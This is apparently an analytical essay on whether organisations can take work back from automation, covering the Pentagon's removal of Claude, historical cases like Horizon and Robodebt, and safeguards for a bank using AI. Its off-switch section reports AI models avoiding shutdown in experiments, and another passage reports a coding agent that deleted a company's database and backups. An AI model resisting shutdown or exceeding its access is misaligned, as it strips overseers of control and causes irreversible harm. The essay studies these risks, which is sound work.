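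The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It argued that existing rules already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. It also said in a statement that it would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command" (quoted in O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Amodei replied that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use, not operational decisions.

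Both sides had a reasonable worry about real authority. If a model refuses a task during an operation, a commander loses a decision to limits that a vendor set and the military cannot change, a problem Park calls stacked delegation. But "lawful" is a loose limit where legislators wrote the law before anyone could search so many records at once.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). Defense Secretary Hegseth allowed more time for the military, giving Anthropic six months to hand its services over to another provider (Bloomberg, *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors*, 2026). The military therefore planned from the first day to change suppliers. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to put its models on the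 classified networks. The war with Iran began the next day, and the military kept using Claude in it.

In early March, the Pentagon formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the first such declaration against an American company, and Anthropic sued. A judge in San Francisco ruled for the company in the summer, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop in late October that 17 former officials had asked the appeals court to rehear the case.

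A memo of 6 March from Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, including from systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had to stop using the products in their defence work. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for work that was critical to national security and had "no viable alternative". A unit requesting one also had to submit a plan for limiting the risk. Exempted use could continue after the six months, according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that Anthropic was offering its models at nominal cost, with engineering support, for as long as the transition took and the government permitted.

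### How much work the removal took

Estimates of how long it would take the Pentagon to replace Claude ranged from minutes to a year and a half, mainly because people were estimating different jobs. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American, in *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, that installing another model is simple. Sources in Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (2026) said that getting an equally powerful tool back onto classified networks could take three months or longer. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use against Iran. Joe Saunders, who runs a company that sells security software to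 the government, said certifying a replacement system would take 12 to 18 months.

On one view, retraining users takes longer than changing the model. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that this affects safety. People who have used Claude for months know which of its answers need a second look. After a switch, they will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones, so Kahn expected slightly more automation bias at first. People who built the most elaborate routines around Claude have the most to relearn.

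Users had practical reasons to resist replacing Claude. A Reuters report in Air Force Times describes developers who would lose the AI agents they had built to sift large amounts of data. A contractor called Claude "the best" and complained that xAI's model Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude because they were still using it to build automated workflows. One official said others complied because "no one wants to end their career over this".

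Some of the delay was deliberate. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to wait, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline, and contractors wondered whether to remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly. Dixit's model predicts this behaviour. When an order might soon be withdrawn, it can make sense to put off an expensive change, so an organisation that wants people to make the change has to persuade them that the order will last.

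But much of the time went on administration, before users had anything new to learn. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that Hegseth's six-month deadline would have fallen on 27 August, but the March memo moved it to 2 September and a nearly identical memo of 2 April moved it to 29 September. The Air Force then took seven weeks to issue its own order, which was less than a page long. Contractors struggled even to list their uses of Claude, because software companies build on one another's products and a customer may not know that an application depends on Anthropic. Any new model also needed security approval, and according to Kahn, installing Microsoft Office takes months in the department.

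*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on 10 September that about 90% of the move was complete. He said that Maven had switched months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The department therefore missed its original August target with at least a tenth of the work left, but it moved most of its classified work in 195 days, much faster than Saunders' figure would suggest. Michael had an interest in making the change look easy. The percentage also doesn't show how hard the remaining systems are to move, and the department has not published what the change cost.

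Michael also said that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and found Grok much faster than both. That contradicts what the contractor told Reuters in the spring. Users may have changed their minds once they had newer models, or the two men may have been talking to different people. If the complaints faded within six months, resistance to a new supplier is temporary.

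### What the department replaced

The department replaced one AI system with several others and didn't try to return the work to people, so the 195 days measure replacement and are very weak evidence about *k*. Even for replacement, the figure may not apply elsewhere. A private firm without classified networks could probably change models much faster, but few firms have a superior who can order the change on pain of dismissal, or a departing supplier that offers to help.

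Some work did go back to people. One official told Reuters that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, a task Claude had previously done. This is a single anonymous account, and it describes people taking over tasks because they had lost their tool, not because anyone had chosen to return decisions to them. Nobody has reported how much longer the work took or whether its quality fell.

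Pressure to use AI continued elsewhere during the removal. An official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for unclassified work, told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in. Another official, who pays for Claude at home, claimed to do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems, which have less capable AI tools. If work seems to take twelve times as long with weaker AI tools, officials are unlikely to volunteer to work without any.

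In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in March, Michael recalled taking the matter to Hegseth and described a "whoa moment" when the department's leaders saw that the military might depend on one company's software with no alternative. In September he said that relying on a single model had been a mistake. Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, expected little disruption from the ban because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models.

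Having several suppliers makes it easier to replace one AI model with another and weakens any one company's hold over the military, but it doesn't make the department any better able to work without AI. In March, retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. OpenAI, Google and xAI could each provide a model to replace Claude, but none of them could supply the analysts needed to do that work without AI.

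## Past automation that stayed and automation that was withdrawn

Older automation is a better guide than the removal of Claude to whether people can take work back from machines, because some organisations did so. The Netherlands replaced voting machines with paper and pencil, and Australia stopped using a formula that had led it to bill people for debts they did not owe. But airlines and the British Post Office kept their automated systems after serious failures.

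Five questions help to compare such cases: what the organisation automated, what went wrong, whether rivals gained from keeping the automation, whether fallback capacity remained, and who had the power to order a return to the previous method.

### The cockpit after Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost its airspeed readings over the Atlantic when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot switched off, as designed, and left two co-pilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet. One of them pulled the nose up. A wing stalls, or stops holding the plane up, when it meets the air at too steep an angle, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011), the plane climbed to 38,000 feet and then fell at 10,000 feet a minute, and at one point the stall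 warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The plane hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people aboard.

The BEA, the French accident investigation agency, found that the co-pilots had never trained for this situation. Three of the ten recommendations it issued in 2011 concerned training in manual flying. Its final report a year later made 25 recommendations, which also covered cockpit design and the inspection of airlines, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash*. Werfelman (2012) reported in the Flight Safety Foundation's *Expect the Unexpected* that the BEA wanted crews to be able to cope with unexpected events, but the agency did not ask airlines to give up the autopilot.

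Regulators took a similar view. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often on ordinary flights. Since 2019 its rules have required airline pilots to practise full stalls, and manual flying without reliable airspeed readings, in a simulator. Another crash in 2009, near Buffalo, New York, did more to bring those rules about. The European Union has required similar training for new airline pilots since December 2019. How much pilots fly by hand in practice is less clear. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that the FAA had no adequate way to check whether pilots were keeping up the skill.

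An airline that abandoned the autopilot would soon fall behind its rivals, because its planes would normally have to fly lower, where jets burn more fuel. In most of the world, planes between 29,000 and 41,000 feet may fly 1,000 feet above one another instead of 2,000, but only if they have a working automatic system for holding altitude. Regulators had already set this requirement when they asked for more manual flying.

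But airlines would probably keep the autopilot even if they had no rivals, because flying has become much safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of death fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Automation deserves only part of the credit, since engines, radar, weather forecasts and training also improved. Still, airlines, passengers and regulators all want to keep the autopilot, so it is hard to describe airlines as trapped by it.

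### Horizon, the system the Post Office cannot replace

Britain's Post Office began installing Horizon, accounting software developed by a company that became part of Fujitsu, in about September 1999. All branches had it by early 2002 and have used some version of it ever since, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Horizon records each transaction and calculates how much money a branch should hold. If a customer pays in £2,000 and a fault records the payment twice, Horizon adds £4,000 to that total and shows a false shortfall of £2,000.

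The subpostmasters who ran the branches had to cover such shortfalls themselves. The Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting based on Horizon's figures, and courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on the system. Post Office staff were entitled to question the figures, so they had formal authority over whom to accuse, but in practice the software often determined the decision. STV News' *Post Office Inquiry* reports the inquiry's findings that the version introduced in 2010 also had bugs and that employees of both Fujitsu and the Post Office knew it. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation when the inquiry published its first volume in July 2025, according to The Independent. *Post Office scandal* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that about 87% of claims had been settled by late October 2026.

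In 2015 the Post Office stopped prosecuting people over these shortfalls. It no longer left the decision to accuse people to Horizon, but it kept using the system. In December 2019 the High Court confirmed that bugs in Horizon could cause the shortfalls.

In 2016 the Post Office's chairman warned of "considerable risk" in changing Horizon, according to a timeline in Computer Weekly's *What will the Post Office scandal bring in 2026?*. The Post Office later tried to move Horizon from Fujitsu's data centres to the cloud, but met technical problems it could not afford to solve and went back to Fujitsu, according to its *Extension of the Data Centre Operations and Central Network Services*. Meanwhile it was building a replacement in-house. Computer Weekly reports that this project ran late and over budget and was eventually labelled "unachievable". In mid-2025 the Post Office abandoned it and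 turned to outside suppliers, according to TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system*.

The Post Office's *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (2025), the official notice of another extension for Fujitsu, explains why Horizon is so hard to leave. Horizon combines systems for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, and it is written in versions of programming languages that are now outdated. No product on the market could do all of this without a lot of extra development. The extra year, to March 2027, costs £41 million and brings the total value of the contract to almost £2.5 billion. The Post Office has some reason to stress the difficulty, because the law lets a public body extend a contract without competition only if changing supplier is impractical. But two failed attempts to move off Horizon suggest that the difficulty is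 real.

Under the latest plan, Fujitsu will leave before Horizon is switched off. The Post Office has agreed a handover for summer 2027, when the consulting firm Accenture is due to take over running the same software from Fujitsu. Accenture is also developing the behind-the-scenes part of the successor, and two other companies are supplying software for the branches. In August 2026 the Post Office's *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme* announced that the contracts were signed and that branches would get the new system in phases. The Post Office was still working out the timetable, so there is no firm date for switching Horizon off. According to the tender, the Post Office's *Horizon Replacement Services* (2025), the contract to run Horizon until then was to last until June 2031, with options to extend to June 2033. If the Post Office needs all of that time, Horizon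 will still be running thirteen and a half years after the High Court's judgment.

Competition explains little of this. The Post Office wouldn't lose customers to rivals by switching to sounder software, and the government, which owns it, could order the change. The government is already paying for it as part of an investment of up to £483 million over two years, described in the UK government's *Government response*. But the Post Office lacks a fallback. In the 1990s its branches kept accounts on paper or with simpler programs. Today more than 11,500 branches handle cash for over 30 banks and building societies, and a clerk can't check a customer's bank balance with a paper ledger.

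### Voting goes back to paper

Dutch voting machines did less proven harm than Horizon, and the government got rid of them much faster. In October 2006 a campaign group led by the hacker Rop Gonggrijp showed on television how to tamper with the Nedap machine, which about 90% of Dutch voters used. Gonggrijp and Willem-Jan Hengeveld explained in a technical paper that anyone with brief access to a machine before an election could control the result almost undetectably. A radio receiver several metres away could also pick up signals that revealed how someone voted.

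Before the election that November, the government withdrew approval from a rival make because of similar radio leaks, and the towns that used it went back to paper at a few weeks' notice. A commission under the former minister Frits Korthals Altes concluded in 2007 that paper was preferable because people could check it, but it still wanted machines to print and count the ballots. In May 2008 the government rejected the printers too, and since then Dutch voters have marked paper ballots with a red pencil and poll workers have counted them by hand.

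Nobody had shown that anyone had rigged a Dutch election, but the demonstration was enough to get the machines withdrawn. Because the ballot is secret, voters cannot check later how a machine recorded their votes, the way bank customers can check a statement against their receipts. Returning to paper was also easy. Some places had never stopped using it, any adult can learn to count ballots in an evening, and politicians, the only people who use the result daily, could wait until morning. Getting Dutch results a few hours later also gives no other country an advantage.

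American officials learned the same lesson in a real election. After the disputed presidential vote of 2000, Congress paid states to replace punch-card machines, and many counties bought touchscreens that kept no paper record. In 2006, the machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice from about 18,000 voters in a race for Congress decided by 369 votes. Voters may have overlooked the race on a badly designed screen, or the machines may have lost votes, and without paper records officials could not determine which. Florida passed a law the next year requiring paper ballots for most voters.

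Other states took much longer, because each runs its own elections and many leave the choice of equipment to counties. Virginia withdrew approval from its remaining paperless machines in September 2017, two months before its election for governor, and the affected towns and counties replaced them in time for the vote. The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, estimated that about one American vote in five still left no paper record in 2016. By 2024 the figure was about one in fifty.

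The United States only partly reversed the automation of vote counting, because scanners still count most paper ballots. But officials can now check the scanners by examining a random sample of ballots, without recounting them all. When one of two candidates wins by 55% to 45%, officials who accept at most a 5% chance of missing a wrong result need to examine about 600 ballots on average to confirm it. That number is nearly the same whether 100,000 people voted or ten million.

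### Throttles and stars

On 21 August 2017 the American destroyer *John S. McCain* was approaching Singapore, steered from touchscreens on the bridge. The captain wanted one sailor to steer and another to control the speed. While moving the speed control to the second sailor's screen, the crew moved the steering there too without noticing, and the helmsman believed he had lost steering. The crew then tried to slow down, but the screen no longer linked the two propellers' throttles, so only the left propeller slowed. The ship swung left into the path of a tanker, and ten sailors died in the collision.

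The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, blamed poor training, poor procedures and the Navy's weak oversight of both. It also criticised the touchscreens. A sailor can feel the position of two physical levers without looking down, but has to read a throttle's position on a screen. The Navy surveyed its crews, who overwhelmingly wanted levers, and announced in 2019 that it would fit levers to destroyers with this type of bridge.

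This return to levers was easy, but it is poor evidence about delegation, because the touchscreen had never decided how fast the ship should go. People set the speed throughout, and the Navy did not need to retrain anyone in a lost skill. Going back to levers also gave no enemy an advantage. The case does support the finding about Patriot's displays, that people may formally control a machine while the design of its controls hides what it is doing.

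Navigation is a closer parallel to delegating decisions. The US Naval Academy dropped its course in navigating by the stars in the late 1990s because satellites made the skill seem obsolete. A navigator with a sextant can fix a ship's position to within a mile or two, while GPS is accurate to within metres. But an enemy can jam GPS signals, send false ones or attack the satellites. The Navy resumed training ships' navigators in the skill in 2011, and the academy brought it back for its students in 2015.

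The skill had survived among merchant officers, who kept learning it because the international convention on seafarers' training requires it. The Navy could therefore relearn it from people who still practised it. A bank would have no such people to learn from if the whole industry had stopped training loan officers. Like aviation regulators after Air France 447, the Navy rebuilt a fallback for a system it meant to keep. A ship that navigated only by sextant would be at a serious disadvantage against one with GPS.

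### Robodebt

In 2016 the Australian government began using an automated scheme, soon known as Robodebt, to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Staff had previously compared tax records with what people had reported and investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. The new system sent up to 20,000 notices a week.

The system was fast because it used averages. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office held yearly figures, so the system divided these by 26. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. The system spreads her A$26,000 over the whole year and treats her as having earned A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, it calculates that she was overpaid A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights and bills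 her for A$5,850. She has to find old payslips to prove that she owes nothing.

People complained publicly within months, but the scheme continued for three years. In November 2019, when it was about to lose a test case, the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. The Federal Court declared one such debt unlawful the same month, and in 2020 the government promised to refund about A$720 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that Robodebt had been "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and had cost about A$565 million more than it saved. The department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging would not comply with the law.

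No rival country would have gained if Australia had stopped earlier, and the pressure for speed came from promised budget savings. Stopping was also unusually simple. The welfare agency still employed people who knew how to check a claim against payslips. They couldn't have checked 20,000 cases a week by hand, but they didn't have to, because a government can collect old debts more slowly without disrupting anything.

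### What separates the cases

| Case | What was automated | What went wrong | Would rivals gain if one actor gave it up? | Did a fallback survive? | Who could order a return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit automation (stayed) | Most routine flying | A crew could not take over | Yes | Mostly | Aviation regulators |
| Satellite navigation (stayed, old skill restored) | Finding a ship's position | The Navy had no backup | Yes | Outside the Navy | The Navy |
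| Horizon (stayed so far) | Branch accounts | False shortfalls | No | No | The government |
| Dutch voting machines (withdrawn) | Casting and counting votes | Results were open to tampering | No | Yes | The government |
| Paperless US machines (mostly withdrawn) | Recording and counting votes | Nobody could check results | No | Yes | Each state separately |
| Navy touchscreen throttles (withdrawn) | Passing on speed orders | A crew lost track of the controls | No | Yes | The Navy |
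| Robodebt (withdrawn) | Calculating debts | False and unlawful debts | No | Yes | The government |

The cases in the table fit fairly well with the idea that competition makes automation hard to withdraw. In both cases where withdrawing the machine would have helped a rival, people kept it and trained for its failure. They withdrew machines only where doing so would not have helped a competitor. Electronic trading also fits, since an exchange that reopened its trading floor while others stayed electronic would have lost its customers. But Horizon stayed in use even though no rival would have gained from its withdrawal, so a lack of competition does not by itself make automation easy to withdraw.

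The lack of a fallback would explain why Horizon stayed. In all four withdrawals, people still knew how to do the work and had the tools to do it. But airlines kept the autopilot even though pilots can still fly by hand, so a fallback makes it possible to go back without giving anyone a reason to. How long a system has been in use may matter most, because old procedures disappear over time and other systems come to depend on the new one. Robodebt lasted three years, and most of the American touchscreens were only a few years old when states began to reject them, whereas Horizon had been running for 20 years by the time of the judgment.

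In almost every case, including Horizon and the cockpit, someone had the power to order everyone back to the earlier method, so that power doesn't explain why some machines stayed and others were withdrawn. It does seem to affect how long a return takes. The Dutch government took 19 months from the television demonstration to its final decision. In the United States, where no single authority ordered the change, a few places still had no paper record 18 years after Sarasota, although Virginia took only two months once it had decided to act.

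People who can withdraw an automated system may also be slow to do so, especially if they chose it. Withdrawal would have required the Australian government to admit that it had billed hundreds of thousands of people without a legal basis, and the Post Office to admit that it had prosecuted innocent people. Both confronted the problem only after people outside the organisation, and a court, forced them to.

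Whether the work can stop while people change the system may explain as much as these three differences, but the table leaves it out. A country has months between elections to print ballots, and a government can suspend debt collection overnight. Post offices have to serve customers six days a week, so the new system must work in each branch from the first morning. Share trading and air defence are more like the post office in this respect. Klarna avoided the problem by adding people to the service while its AI kept running it.

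These seven cases don't establish a general rule. If rivalry made no difference and chance had picked which three of the seven machines stayed, the two with a rival would both have been among them one time in seven. A rule that combines rivalry with fallback fits all seven cases, but so would many other rules written after seeing the outcomes. The cases are also hand-picked, and well-known reversals tend to be dramatic. A quiet reversal, such as a company going back to doing its payroll by hand, would not appear in any inquiry report.

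The situation that matters most for competitive pressure is one in which each rival would lose by withdrawing automation alone, but all would gain by withdrawing it together. The history contains no clear example of competitors who escaped this situation, or who tried to and failed. In most of the cases where automation was withdrawn, a single organisation could act without anyone else's agreement. American states had to act separately, but they do not compete for voters. Airlines do compete, but a joint return to manual flying would probably have killed passengers.

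Delegation to modern AI could be easier or harder to reverse than delegation to these machines. Replacing one language model with another should be easier than replacing Horizon, because both models take instructions in ordinary language. The Pentagon switched models for most of its classified work in 195 days. But mistakes may be harder to prove. Anyone billed under Robodebt could redo the division by 26 and compare the answer with a payslip. A loan applicant rejected by an AI model has no such calculation to check, and the bank may not be able to explain the rejection either.

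## What one organisation can do to keep delegation reversible

A bank can make its use of AI easier to reverse without waiting for its rivals or a new law. The table applies seven safeguards to the bank that receives 10,000 loan applications a month and would need 33 officers to decide them all by hand.

| Safeguard | What the bank does | What it mainly helps with |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible actions only | Lets the model make offers but not pay out money | Undoing an outcome |
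| Staged rollout | Gives the model 1% of applications, then 10%, then half | Going back while the officers are still there |
| Expiring authority | Ends the model's permission each year unless the board renews it | Taking the decision back |
| Interchangeable parts | Keeps a second supplier's model ready | Replacing the system |
| Stop control | Can freeze the model and hold the applications | Preventing further harm |
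| Staffed fallback | Keeps five officers who decide loans unaided | Taking the decision back |
| Drills | Switches the model off for a day each quarter | Taking the decision back |

### Actions that can be undone

People can easily overestimate what they can undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for completely reversing an AI agent's action. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person restoring it must be able to do so without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. If an agent wrongly cuts a customer's credit limit, the bank can meet all three conditions by restoring the limit within the hour, unless a shop has already acted on the change by declining her card.

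Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents use, such as commands for editing files or sending messages, by how far people can recover from their effects. Of the 203 tools that do more than read information, 115 fell into the least recoverable class, so banning that class would remove more than half of the tools with which an agent can change anything. These ratings are drafts made with AI help. When Sufi reviewed a sample, again with AI help, 75 of 148 ratings stayed the same and most of the others became stricter. Agents may seldom use the least recoverable tools, since Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of its agents' actions were irreversible, but a firm that bans them will still be at a disadvantage to rivals that allow them.

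Undoing an action can also cause new damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a saved copy of a file brought back the original text but erased what a colleague had written since. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that restoring a file does not retract a software release. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, calls rollback "the rarest capability" in such systems and finds it even rarer for effects outside the system, such as payments.

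Backups help only if the agent can't reach them. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent at a start-up called PocketOS found an access key, used it to get into the live database, and deleted the database and its backups. Somebody also has to notice that an action needs undoing, so reversibility is of little use without the independent checks that Sisodia recommends.

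### Granting authority in stages and letting it lapse

While officers still decide most applications, the bank can take the model's share back in an afternoon. Staged rollout makes use of this, but the bank must run two processes side by side and wait for results. If 2% of the officers' loans default and 3% of the model's do, the bank needs about 3,800 loans of each kind to detect the difference reliably by the usual statistical standards. At the 1% stage the model decides 100 applications a month, so this would take more than three years even if it approved every one. A rollout lasting a few weeks will catch crashes and absurd decisions but not slightly worse judgement, and a bank whose rivals have already automated is unlikely to wait three years.

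The bank should also keep its officers until well after the last stage, and test whatever it plans to go back to. Knight Capital's engineers restored their earlier software during a failure, and it turned out to contain the fault.

If the model's authority over lending expires every December unless the board renews it, lending decisions return to the loan officers by default. Before each renewal, someone must show that the model still does better than people. But a bank with no loan officers left cannot let the authority lapse, so its board will renew it whatever the evidence. The Post Office kept extending its Horizon contract for the same reason.

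Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes adjusting authority continuously instead. The organisation gives the AI's recommendation a weight α between 0 and 1, and gives the remaining weight to a reference process that it has validated independently:

decision = α × AI recommendation + (1 − α) × reference recommendation.

If the AI recommends lending a company €10 million, the reference process recommends €6 million and α, the weight on the AI's recommendation, is 0.25, the company gets €7 million. Raising α depends mainly on the AI's tested record and little on its own statements of confidence. In Dixon's simulations, this policy scored best when the AI's quality was fragile, improving or high. When the AI was persistently poor, a simpler rule that pulled decisions towards the reference did better.

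The formula needs a reference recommendation for every decision. If officers supply it, they stay in practice, but the bank gives up much of what it saved by delegating. If a second model supplies it, the bank saves money and the officers lose their skills anyway.

### A spare model and a stop button

To change models quickly, the bank needs standard connections between its systems, its own copy of its data, and a second model that it has already tested. Like the Pentagon's modular designs, these steps make a model easier to replace but don't help anyone work without AI. The second model may fail along with the first if both run on the same company's cloud or make the same mistakes.

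A stop button works well when the system has a safe state, a condition in which it can wait without doing harm. A lending model has one, because applications can sit in a queue. A ship's air defence has none during an attack, and a trading firm that uses its kill switch still holds whatever it has bought.

Even the bank's safe state is safe only briefly, because almost 500 applications arrive each working day and five officers can decide about 70. After a week, some 2,000 applicants are waiting or have gone to a competitor. Managers who know this will hesitate to press the button when they only suspect a fault, which is when pressing it would do the most good.

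### The off-switch game

A stop button is also useless if the machine prevents people from pressing it. A machine pursuing almost any goal may have a reason to do so, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a machine would do better to leave the button alone.

In their game, the machine tries to do what is good for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her decide. Suppose it estimates a 60% chance that the action is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If she knows which case is true, she will allow the good action and block the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. This is 4 more than acting at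 once, because her choice reflects information that the machine lacks.

If she makes the wrong choice with probability *r*, whichever case is true, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *r*) − 0.4 × 10 × *r* = 6 − 10*r*.

This drops below 2 when she errs more than 40% of the time, which is how often the machine would be wrong if it acted alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

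Overconfidence makes the machine much less likely to defer. Suppose it wrongly puts the chance of a good result at 95%. It then calculates an expected value of 9 for acting, and will defer only to someone who errs less than 5% of the time. If the person errs 10% of the time, it calculates 8.5 for deferring and therefore acts. Since the true chance is still 60%, acting yields 2 on average, while deferring would have yielded 5. Designers can't fix this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine that unsure of what people want would not be useful.

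Nominal oversight also removes the machine's reason to defer. If the reviewer approves everything, deferring leads to the same result as acting. Time pressure can have the same effect, since the game includes no penalty for asking. If the delay lowers the payoff by 5, perhaps because a faster rival wins the customer, deferring yields only 1 and the machine does better by acting. So competitive pressure can give the machine, as well as the firm, a reason to leave people out.

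Later work found more exceptions. In an example from *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), a person wants to delete some files. She can see whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the machine can detect which of the two its deletion code fits. Running code that fits scores 3 on the old system and 5 on the new one. New code crashes the old system and scores −5, while old code merely fails on the new system and scores −1. If all four combinations are equally likely, a machine that always asks before running the code scores 1 on average. It scores 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The best plan can therefore sometimes bypass the person, even though she is perfectly rational and shares the machine's goal. The paper also shows that giving the person more information, or the machine less,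 can make the machine defer less often.

A machine that asks a person before acting may also misunderstand the answer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes an assistant that estimates the value of a hotel booking at anywhere between −10 and 90, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant mistakes a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, booking without asking is worth more on average. Neth adds that a machine designed to give extra weight to the worst outcomes might avoid information altogether, because it could be misleading.

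In *The Oversight Game* (2025), a machine learns from rewards over many steps to ask a human when the risk is high and act alone when it is low. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) suggests giving a machine the goal of being shut down, so that one powerful enough to escape control would switch itself off. The paper warns that the machine might do so destructively, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off.

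These theoretical models describe ideal reasoners, and the design of current AI doesn't guarantee that it reasons this way. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems, then warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three models, all released in 2025, avoided shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. An instruction to comply cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the three models they tested stopped avoiding shutdown once the instructions explained how to comply.

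Thorstad concludes that such results are weak evidence that people would struggle to shut down a system about to cause a catastrophe. That seems right, since the models were doing harmless sums and may have misread what people wanted. But a bank needs its agent to stop even when staff word the instruction badly, as they do in an emergency. Thorstad also argues that the available technical fixes make models perform worse, so firms that compete on performance will be reluctant to adopt them.

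### What a fallback is worth

A bank can keep staff trained to lend without AI as insurance against the model failing. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of failing badly in any year, and a failure costs 100 without this fallback or 20 with it. The fallback saves 80 when the model fails, so it is worth paying up to 0.05 × 80 = 4 a year for it. It is worth more if the model might get worse slowly instead of failing suddenly, because trained staff also lower *k*, the cost of returning lending decisions to people.

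If the fallback costs 3 a year, the bank gains 1 a year on average by keeping it. But the cost appears in its accounts every year, while the benefit appears about once in 20 years. The chance of getting through five years without a failure is 0.95⁵, or 77%, so a manager who cuts the fallback and changes jobs after five years will probably look prudent. In the meantime, the bank can offer cheaper loans.

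Cutting the fallback may even be the right choice for the bank's owners. If customers bear 60% of the losses with or without the fallback, it saves the bank only 32 per failure, an average of 1.6 a year. If the bank bears all the losses but has only 50 in capital, its owners can't lose more than 50, so the fallback saves them 30 per failure, an average of 1.5 a year. In both cases the owners would drop a fallback that costs 3 a year, although keeping it would be better for owners and customers together.

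A small fallback is much cheaper than a full one. Five officers can decide 1,500 applications a month, or 15% of the total. If the bank picks these at random and hides the model's score, the officers stay in practice on both easy and hard cases, and the bank can compare their decisions with the model's. They couldn't replace the model in an outage, but they could handle the most urgent applications and train new colleagues. Under pressure to save time, the bank may start showing them the score, which would weaken the unaided judgement it is paying them to maintain.

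### Drills and real outages

A drill without the model gives officers practice and shows which forms, passwords and procedures no longer work, but it slows service for a day. Managers can easily inflate the results by announcing the drill in advance and bringing in extra staff. One day without the model is also a poor test of whether the bank could manage for a month.

Experience in other industries suggests that manual fallbacks can work in a real emergency. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. The equipment still had manual controls, and the crews knew how to use them. Security specialists warned at the time that companies with more automated grids might find it harder to restore power by hand.

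Netflix has the best-known drills. Its Chaos Monkey program shuts down the company's servers at random, so engineers have to build a service that survives such failures. In September 2014 Amazon had to restart many of the machines Netflix rented, including 218 database servers. Twenty-two of those failed to restart, and Netflix's software replaced them without interrupting the service.

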